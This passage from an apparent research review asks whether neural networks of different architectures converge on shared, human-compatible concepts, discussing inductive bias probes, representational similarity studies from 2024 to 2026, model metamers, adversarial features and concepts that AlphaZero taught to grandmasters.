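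Kepler could also predict orbits, using his observation that they are ellipses. Newton's laws explain why orbits are ellipses, and they can be used to calculate things that Kepler's can't, such as the strength of the force on a planet. To test which kind of knowledge the transformer had, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.

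They then trained it on force strengths from a larger set of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five left out distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the samples contained enough information to find it.

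Three language models from 2025 also did badly on a small version of the task. But the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### The inductive bias probe

The force test is an example of a more general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. The probe tests whether a network uses a particular description of the world, called the state, when it learns something new. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe has four steps.

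1. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, such as a random 0 or 1 for each possible state.
2. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Give every copy the same new inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same answer, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different answers.

The labels depend only on the state, so how a copy labels new inputs shows which inputs the network treats as alike. In the orbit test, where the labels were numbers calculated from the state, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

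The researchers also compared five architectures on two simpler worlds. In the lattice, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the state is its position. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Before the probe, every network had learned to predict the next move, and its top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the state.

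| Network | Lattice: same state, same answer | Lattice: different states, different answers | Othello: same state, same answer | Othello: different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

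On the lattice, the LSTM did best and the transformer worst, which fits the idea that a recurrent network naturally keeps a running position. But the transformer could also easily have found the position by averaging the moves so far, as the transformers did for the grid walkers.

The order changes in Othello, where the transformer has the highest score for treating equal boards alike and the LSTM the lowest. This ranking is fragile. A transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 on the same measure, so learning Othello did not raise the transformer's score. With 500 examples in each small dataset instead of 100, Mamba came first with 0.65 and the transformer fell to 0.58. The probe may also miss some of what the transformer learned. After learning Othello, the transformer could be trained to judge which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from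 scratch.

All five architectures were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. The plain recurrent network scored 0.52 at telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same and 0.80 when they differed. Each network had learned to predict the next move, and boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for that purpose. The training task therefore seems to have given all five a similar concept, one coarser than the board.

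### Kepler or Newton

Building more physics into a model can change the result. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who trained a graph network on orbital data. The network represented bodies as points and their interactions as links, and it had Newton's laws of motion built in. The researchers recovered Newton's law of gravity from it.

A follow-up to the orbit experiment, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much weaker assumptions may be enough. It reports that the original transformer represented space poorly. The model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with a random code, so neighbouring bins began no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these codes had an R² of only 0.86.

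They gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small mistakes would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions the attention could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse measurements, with an R² of about 0.999 for force.

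Two successive positions are enough to calculate either set of quantities in these simplified systems, so the networks differ in which set is easy to read out. The attention window is part of the architecture, so architecture seems to determine which concept a network uses here. But humans use both concepts, and both describe orbits well, so this result is less worrying for the natural abstractions hypothesis than the five nonsensical force laws.

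The transformer with 100 positions made smaller errors than the force version, probably because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Training only for prediction would therefore not favor Newton's concept. The researchers suspect that the force version would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

### When do more data settle the matter?

Anyone with two candidate concepts in mind can check whether more varied data or a richer task would decide between them.

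1. Look for an input on which the two concepts lead to different outputs. If there is none, more data of the same kind can't help. The choice then depends on pressures inside the network, such as a penalty on large weights, or on a new task that requires one of the concepts.
2. If such inputs exist, check whether the training data contain them. If not, inductive bias decides, however large the dataset is, as it did for parity.
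3. If the data do contain them, check that there are too many to memorize.

In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple feature predicted the label correctly for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature was always right, so some examples favoured the complex features. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple one. They scored up to 99.9% on the training data but about 95% on new data, apparently because they had memorized the exceptions. In principle, a large enough dataset would make memorizing the exceptions harder than learning a complex feature.

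Enough photographs of cows on beaches and in barns would distinguish the cow from the meadow. A richer task would also help, such as writing captions that mention both the animal and the background. A task can even determine which form of a concept a model learns, by making that form useful. For example, adding numbers in three-digit blocks led transformers to represent remainders that they did not need for sums below 1,000.

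The check works only if someone can name both candidates. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since a researcher has to propose a state before testing for it. One way around this is to train several architectures on the same data and look for inputs on which they disagree, because each disagreement points to a choice that the data left open. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the architectures may share a bias. Shah and colleagues' three architectures did, so they would have agreed even on inputs where the simple feature contradicted all the others.

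## Do the differences shrink as models become more capable?

Some differences shrink. As transformers become larger and more capable, their representations agree more on which inputs are similar, even when one model processes images and the other processes captions. The representations agree much less on how far apart the inputs are, and researchers dispute whether that agreement grows. Nearly all the studies of growth compare transformers with other transformers, so it remains unclear whether architecture matters less in larger models.

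### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data, objectives and architectures are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and larger models are supposed to recover more of the reality behind them.

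They first compared 78 image models that varied in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each could solve, and measured neighbour overlap within each group. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more than models that solved few did. Because objective and data varied along with architecture, this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

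Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They tested whether pictures that are neighbours in an image model have captions that are neighbours in a language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. The highest score was 0.16, which is far above chance (about 0.01) but means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

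### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues argue that larger models should agree, partly because every extra task rules out some solutions. A network that only has to separate cats from cars can use almost any difference between them, but one that must also name breeds and describe scenes has fewer ways to succeed. They also argue that larger networks can represent more functions. If one representation is best, two small networks may be unable to reach it and end up with different substitutes, while two large networks can both reach it.

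These two arguments are mainly about what a network computes. Networks that give the same answers on the training data can still differ internally, as Huh and colleagues point out. Braun and colleagues provide an extreme example, a hidden layer arranged in the shape of an elephant. Huh and colleagues therefore add simplicity bias as a third reason to expect convergence. They argue that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so, which means that networks should end up with the same few solutions as they grow.

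The argument from simplicity has to show that models with the same answers also have the same concepts, and it assumes that all deep networks have the same simplicity bias. If architectures have different biases, strengthening those biases can make the architectures differ more. Suppose two architectures can each learn solution A or solution B, and A is simpler for one while B is simpler for the other. If each independently learns its simpler solution 60% of the time, they learn the same solution in 48% of cases. If both biases strengthen as the models grow, until each learns its simpler solution 99% of the time, they learn the same solution in only about 2% of cases.

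The parity experiments suggest that such cases exist, since the recurrent network tracked parity while the transformers seemed to count ones. It is also unclear whether size strengthens the bias. Teney and colleagues found that widening a network with random weights did not affect how simple its functions were, but changing the activation function had a large effect.

### An ideal learner without an architecture

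Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized learner whose final representation they can calculate. It sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If f(a) is its representation of observation a, the best possible learner satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If cups and saucers occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is log 8. Two observations are therefore similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance.

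Architecture doesn't appear in the formula, so any two learners that reach the optimum agree on every similarity. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only text also agree, provided that pictures and texts correspond one to one. For example, Huh and colleagues derived one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from text. Both roughly resembled the layout of human colour perception.

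The formula leaves out architecture because it assumes that the learner reaches the optimum, which an architecture's bias could prevent. Real pictures also have many possible captions, and language models are trained on a different objective, predicting the next word. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, adds the objection that the end point is a statistic of the data. On this view, the mathematics supports convergence on patterns in how people use words and pictures, which can change over time, and doesn't require an ideal reality behind them.

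### How size inflates similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width. If two networks' activity is pure noise and they are compared on 1,024 inputs, their expected CKA is about 0.11 with 128 units each, 0.5 with 1,024 units and 0.8 with 4,096 units. In a wide network, the random activity for each input is much more similar to itself than to the activity for any other input. Both networks' similarity tables therefore have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike. Real activity varies mostly along a few directions, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

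The other cause is depth, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes with the shuffling method that You and colleagues later adopted. The method applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network and sets the threshold c so that only 5% of shuffled results exceed it. The corrected score is again (raw − c)/(1 − c).

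The shuffled networks are as wide and deep as the real ones, so their scores are inflated by the same amount. When Gröger and colleagues tested the method on noise, the corrected scores stayed at zero for every size.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only nearby inputs showed no agreement about distances after the correction. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

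### Neighbours among 15 million pictures

Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, so two pictures can be neighbours without being very similar. A picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles to be near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

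Koepke and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both are good matches. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories.

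In the larger collections, the overlap between two language models, or between two image models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Models that learn from the same kind of data share much of the fine detail, so it is not just noise. These results suggest that different kinds of data produce different fine-grained concepts, but they don't show that different architectures do.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether newer ones continue the upward trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than the best one in the 2024 study had higher scores, but their agreement with the image model levelled off. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. So, at least by this measure, a model can become better at reasoning without agreeing more with an image model.

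Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found the same fall with captioned photographs from another collection. When the number of photographs increased from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between image and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap hardly changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starts. Pairs of different image models were in between, typically losing more than half of their overlap. The fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, and small differences between models matter more at shorter distances.

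### Relations and distances

In September 2026, You et al. disputed that the agreement is only local. They argued that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, since it compares the whole arrangement and also uses exact distances. To separate these two differences, they used their global version of neighbour overlap, which compares the shortest set of links joining all the inputs in each model. This global score rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs of models.

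Agreement weakened when the distances also had to match. The score for neighbours kept 85.6% of its value under the tolerant setting, 39.2% under a stricter one and 5.8% under one stricter still. The figures for the global links were almost the same. Agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the requirement became stricter.

The three percentages are consistent with an average difference of about 17% between two models' distances for a shared pair of neighbours, with many small differences and a few large ones. That seems modest, since two people could differ by that much about how alike a cup and a mug are and still share both concepts. So the disagreement about exact distances probably matters less for the natural abstractions hypothesis than the disagreement about fine-grained neighbours.

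Shi and colleagues question whether You and colleagues' global score is global. The shortest set of links always joins each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. Links between larger groups also matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

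### Can the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues also argued that the correction can remove a real trend. In an invented example, a small model has a raw CKA of 0.50 with an image model and a threshold of 0.20, so its corrected score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model has a higher raw score of 0.60 but a threshold of 0.40, so its corrected score falls to 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33.

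The threshold can be too high for the best-matching pair of layers. Chance similarity is largest in layers whose activity spreads over many directions, and Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows the largest chance level among all pairs of layers. The same amount is deducted from the best-matching pair's score, even if its chance level is much lower.

The trend is the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

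| Language models | Raw trend | Corrected trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The CKA trend remained after the correction for Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. It also kept at least its direction in all four families when Shi and colleagues chose one layer in advance instead of taking the best pair. A version of CKA that already adjusts for chance barely changed under the correction. So the loss of the CKA trend doesn't show that larger models fail to converge in their overall arrangement.

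The evidence for a real global trend is fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it still reversed. The trend can also depend on how the data are prepared. Most of these studies follow Huh and colleagues in capping extreme values in the activity before comparing it. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving out this step changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, whose growth is the best-supported result in this dispute.

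### Differences that more data do not remove

Shi and colleagues also studied small models in which they could prove what happens as the training data grow, including a linear network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The best solutions all give the same output, but they can stretch the compressed layer in different ways, as in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. Without a penalty on large weights, no two training runs produced matching distances in that layer at any sample size, even with unlimited data. With the penalty, the distances matched reliably from about 4,000 examples.

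In a related case, two learners have different training objectives, both variants of the pair-matching task in Huh and colleagues' theory. With enough data, they rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, but one compresses long distances more than the other however much data they see. For eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners had exactly the same order after 270 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion.

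These models are far simpler than a language model, and several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on trained image networks. Still, the results help explain why models' representations could match in which inputs are neighbours but differ in the distances between inputs. They also show that two networks with the same architecture can differ because of their training procedure or objective.

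### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, as they answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took each model's decision point to be the first layer from which a simple classifier could tell better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

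The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before the decision point and 0.274 in the layers after it. Models therefore seem to process questions similarly but produce answers differently. Inflation can't explain the low score because it only raises scores. But the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, so the result depends on how one divides the layers. The last layers also prepare a word from each model's own vocabulary, which could make them differ even if the models reasoned alike.

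The models were also more similar on problems that most of them got wrong. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on the hard problems, which at most four of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the easy ones, which at least ten solved. Adding the two largest models left the gap about the same. If models converged because they were getting closer to the truth, we would expect them to be more similar on the easy problems.

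This result varies a lot by subject. The gap was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but almost zero for common sense. In mathematics the gap reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The average over the four subjects is about 0.02. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, whereas several lines of reasoning can lead to a correct answer about science. That would fit Huh and colleagues' argument that harder requirements leave fewer solutions, but Usama and Chang proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

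### What untrained networks already share

Usama and Chang also compared models with random weights, which have learned nothing. These models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. So a high score between two trained transformers is not, by itself, evidence that they learned the same thing.

Untrained networks can agree because they process the same questions, and two questions that share many words produce similar activity even after a random calculation. The standard parts of a transformer probably preserve much of that similarity. Usama and Chang conclude that training moves models apart from a common starting point. Their result also fits a reading more favourable to the natural abstractions hypothesis, in which training replaces a trivial similarity based on shared words with a smaller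 but more meaningful one.

Stitching can help tell these readings apart. Bansal and colleagues found that stitching an untrained network into a trained one greatly reduced accuracy, so the similarity networks have before training is not enough to do a task. CKA alone can't show how much of the 0.612 is useful.

All the untrained models were transformers, so Usama and Chang's experiment can't distinguish whether the score of 0.864 mostly reflects their shared design or the questions. Comparing a random transformer with a random recurrent network would help, since a much lower score would point to the shared design and an equal score would point to the questions.

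### Can prior training replace architecture?

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of a network's architecture with those of its starting weights. The study used 430 models, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. The researchers trained each model on many small tasks, adjusting its starting weights and learning rates until it could learn a new task in a single training step on a few examples. They then compared these models with networks of the same architectures trained from random weights.

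In the easiest test, the networks saw a few of 16 objects and had to work out a rule such as "red and not striped". With five examples, networks that began from random weights scored between 63.5% and 73.4%, depending on their architecture and whether they saw pictures or strings of bits. After practice, they scored between 82.3% and 85.8%. With 15 examples, all the practised networks scored within one percentage point of each other.

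In a harder test, the networks had to recognize handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. They saw five examples of each of 20 characters, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows their accuracy as a percentage.

| Architecture | Random weights | Practice on 30 alphabets | Practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
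| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

Training on the full set of alphabets reduced the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer from 62 points to 5, but training on a narrower set left a gap of 34 points. The convolutional network's score fell least with the narrower set, presumably because it doesn't need to learn from examples that a character can appear anywhere in the picture. The LSTM performed poorly throughout.

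The third task was to work out the divisor in a remainder calculation from noisy examples. After training on odd divisors, the architectures did fairly well on even ones in the same range, and the large differences between them mostly disappeared. But every architecture failed badly when trained on divisors up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40.

If pretraining on a huge amount of text works like this kind of practice, architecture should matter little for questions the text covers well and more for unfamiliar ones. In the parity experiments, the networks likewise agreed on ordinary strings and differed on unusual ones. However, Bencomo and colleagues measured accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy can use different concepts. Their models were also small, and the practice tasks closely resembled the test tasks.

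### Transformers compared with transformers

Most of the evidence in the 2026 dispute comes from transformers. The language and image models that Gröger, You, Shi and their colleagues compared were all transformers, as were Usama and Chang's 16 language models. These studies vary the size of the models and the kind of data but not the broad architecture, so they can't show whether transformers and recurrent networks become more alike as they grow.

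Leading language models also learn from overlapping collections of web pages and split text into word fragments in similar ways. Fu and colleagues showed that how numbers are split can determine how a transformer represents them, so models may agree partly because engineers made the same choice. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason like people and favour designs that run well on the available chips. Both habits could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

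Comparisons between transformers and Mamba-type models are more informative, because Mamba carries information forward differently. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* covers two models of each kind and a hybrid that alternates the two kinds of layer. The agreement about neighbours appeared early in pretraining, so it doesn't seem to depend on the abilities models gain later.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* found the clearest differences in rare cases. Pythia, the transformer, had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba put unrelated oddities into the same feature. The paper attributes this to Mamba's need to save space in its fixed-size memory. The difference might disappear in larger models with more memory, but the study compared models at only one size.

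### What a clean test would vary

A clean test would train several architectures at several sizes and from several random starts, keeping the text, tokens, objective and optimizer the same. Researchers could then place the similarity between architectures on a scale. The bottom would be the similarity between two untrained networks with different architectures, and the top would be the similarity between two trained networks that differ only in their random starts.

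Suppose the bottom is 0.2, the top is 0.8, and a transformer and a recurrent network score 0.5. The two architectures are then halfway to being as alike as two copies of one design. The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that the fraction, here one half, should rise towards 1 as the models grow and learn from more data. If each architecture has its own simplicity bias and the data don't overcome it, the fraction should level off below 1 or fall.

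Training the same architecture on different text, or on text split differently, would show how much similarity comes from shared data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so part of any similarity may come from the inputs. A useful test would include large collections of inputs, in which fine distinctions matter, and unusual inputs like the strings with too many ones.

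Fu and colleagues came close to this design by comparing models trained on the same web pages, but most of those models were about the same size, so the comparison can't show a trend with size.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that agreement between models does not establish what their internal states represent, so that question would remain open even if the differences clearly shrank. The paper uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light produces the same internal state as a dog, the state could represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it could represent anything that looks like a dog in poor light. Two networks that both respond this way would agree perfectly, but either interpretation could still be correct. The paper suggests looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, which similarity scores do not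 measure.

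## Would concepts shared by all networks be human ones?

Concepts shared by all networks would not necessarily be human ones. Networks that learn from similar data in similar ways can share a concept that people lack, as image classifiers have done. But this seems to depend on a narrow training task, and many of the strangest features of networks appear in only one network. The best-documented concepts new to people come from the chess program AlphaZero, and human experts could apparently learn most of the ones they were shown.

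Wentworth has good reason to treat convergence and human-compatibility as separate claims. Agreement among a hundred networks on a concept is evidence about people only if whatever made the networks agree also affects people. Collisions in a gas erase the same information for every observer, whereas labelled photographs or a penalty on large weights affect only the networks.

### Three grades of alien concept

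An alien concept has no short translation into human concepts, but this can be true to different degrees.

- A teachable concept has no human name yet, but people can learn it from examples. This is the mildest grade, since a concept stops being alien once people have learned it.
- An unwieldy concept has a description in human terms, but even the shortest one is too long to be useful.
- An untracked concept depends on something that people neither perceive nor work out. Two situations can be alike in everything people track and still differ in this concept, so no description in human terms captures it, however long.

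How human a concept is depends on people's instruments as well as their brains. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see. People could not track these markings until they had film that recorded ultraviolet light, but now one photograph is enough to explain them. Four architectures learned a disc of belief states from the qubit process. Few people think in those terms, but the disc can also be taught, because two numbers describe each state.

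### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

A pattern can be informative even if people cannot see it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (32 by 32 pixels, with three colours each). In photographs of cats, the same arbitrary half of these numbers are on average 2 higher than usual and the rest are 2 lower, while in photographs of dogs the pattern is reversed. Each number also varies by about 50 from one photograph to the next, so nobody could see the pattern.

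A network can add up all 3,072 numbers with the right signs. The pattern then contributes 6,144 to the total, while the random variation, if independent from number to number, grows only to about 2,800. The total distinguishes cats from dogs about 99% of the time. This concept is unwieldy for someone who can read the image file, because describing it takes 3,072 plus and minus signs, and untracked for someone who can only look at the picture.

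*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, argued that real photographs contain many such patterns, which it called non-robust features. These features predict the label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. To test this, the researchers changed each photograph slightly until a trained ResNet-50 put it in a different class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", and every label in the new dataset looked wrong to a person.

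In one version, each class was always labeled as the next class, so a network that learned the visible features would have done worse than guessing on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on this version still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so they must have learned from the invisible changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five convolutional architectures on this kind of data. The better an architecture then did on ordinary photographs, the more often images altered to fool the original ResNet-50 also fooled standard networks of that architecture. They attribute this to the features being in the data, so that different networks find similar ones. If they are right, networks can converge on features that are not human-compatible.

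Later work suggests that the convergence is narrower. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether the same features help networks trained in other ways, such as without labels. The non-robust features, which people can't see, lost most of their usefulness, while features that people can recognize kept theirs. Images altered to fool networks trained in one way hardly ever fooled networks trained in another. The non-robust features therefore seem to be shared by networks that learn to assign labels. The natural abstractions hypothesis is about summaries that help with many kinds of prediction, so this result is less damaging to it than the 2019 one.

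The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, even though the changes that exploit them look like noise. This is hard to reconcile fully with the 2023 result, because if they do, non-robust features should presumably stay useful across training methods too.

Most of this case is due to differences in sensory input and the training task. Networks receive exact pixel values, which human eyes do not, and a labelling task rewards the use of any pattern that correlates with the label. Architecture probably contributes too, because images designed to fool one kind of network often fail to fool another.

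### Images that look alike only to a network

A network can also ignore differences that people notice. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, because the eye reduces both to the same signals. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise until a layer responded to it almost as it did to a photograph, a method Athanasiadis and colleagues later used for stitching. They checked that the two responses were far more alike than the responses to two unrelated photographs, and that the network gave the photograph and the altered noise the same label. Then they asked people which of 16 categories the new image belonged to.

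A layer that records only the sum of two pixels responds the same way to values of 100 and 100 as to 0 and 200, so no later layer can distinguish the two pairs. As later layers discard more information, the network treats more images as identical.

Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks. People recognized metamers from the early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance by the last layers, while the networks recognized the metamers as easily as the original photographs. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two speech networks, whose metamers sounded like noise.

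Five of the ten networks were trained on larger datasets, and they showed the same decline. Training on repainted images, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not help either. Training on images altered to fool the network made the metamers of every image network tested easier to recognize, though still harder than real photographs.

The researchers also modified a convolutional network to smooth out fine detail before shrinking the image. People then recognized many more of the metamers from its middle layers, but hardly any more from its final layers. A second design, with a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex, was just as hard to fool as the first but had less recognizable metamers.

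Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the various image networks, the metamers that other networks recognized tended to be the ones that people recognized. Much of the gap between people and networks therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, and what networks have in common is closer to what people see. This favours the natural abstractions hypothesis.

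The gap may also matter less for ordinary images, because the search for a metamer starts from noise and usually ends at an image unlike anything in the training data. A network could treat all ordinary photographs much as people do and still have bizarre metamers. But comparisons with the brain on ordinary photographs can fail to reveal the gap, since networks with very different metamers matched brain responses about equally well.

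People might have individual quirks too. Feather and colleagues could not check this, because their method of making metamers requires full access to a system's internal activity. *MAME*, a later method, instead uses people's perceptual judgments to guide the search for metamers.

### Metamers made by groups of networks

If the strange metamers come from quirks of individual networks, an image that is a metamer for several networks at once should look more natural. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adjusting an image for ten steps to fit one network, then ten steps to fit the next, for 40,000 steps in all. One group had four convolutional networks and another had four vision transformers. The paper measured recognizability as the share of metamers that about 25 other networks classified correctly.

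The convolutional group produced recognizable metamers even from late layers, with an average score of about 42%, while earlier attempts had usually stayed below 20%. The transformer group's late-layer metamers looked unnatural and were not recognizable. Metamers from transformers trained to resist fooling looked natural, but other networks still recognized them poorly.

Lukas and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly affects what a network ignores, and that convolution is closer to human vision because it also works on small neighbourhoods. The first conclusion is plausible, although the architecture groups also differed in size and training recipe. The evidence for the second is weak because the scores came from other networks instead of people. If most of those networks were convolutional, metamers made by convolutional networks would have had an advantage. People may also easily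 recognize the natural-looking metamers that networks failed to recognize.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a useful test because a program can learn it without human data. AlphaZero learned only from the rules and from playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts.

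Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They used both AlphaZero's neural network, which evaluates positions, and its search through possible continuations.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions are likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
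2. For each position, they compared the line of moves that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's activity, using as few units as possible, that stayed higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Each set of weights is a candidate concept. Reversing the comparison finds concepts that the chosen line avoids.
3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It studied some example positions, and the researchers tested it on others.
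4. They tested whether the concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild the weights from the directions in which the network's activity varied during grandmasters' games, and again from the directions in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better fit.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 in every 1,000. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

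The researchers also have evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. However, the network had trained only on AlphaZero's own games, so it may just be better at separating positions like those in its training.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

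| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

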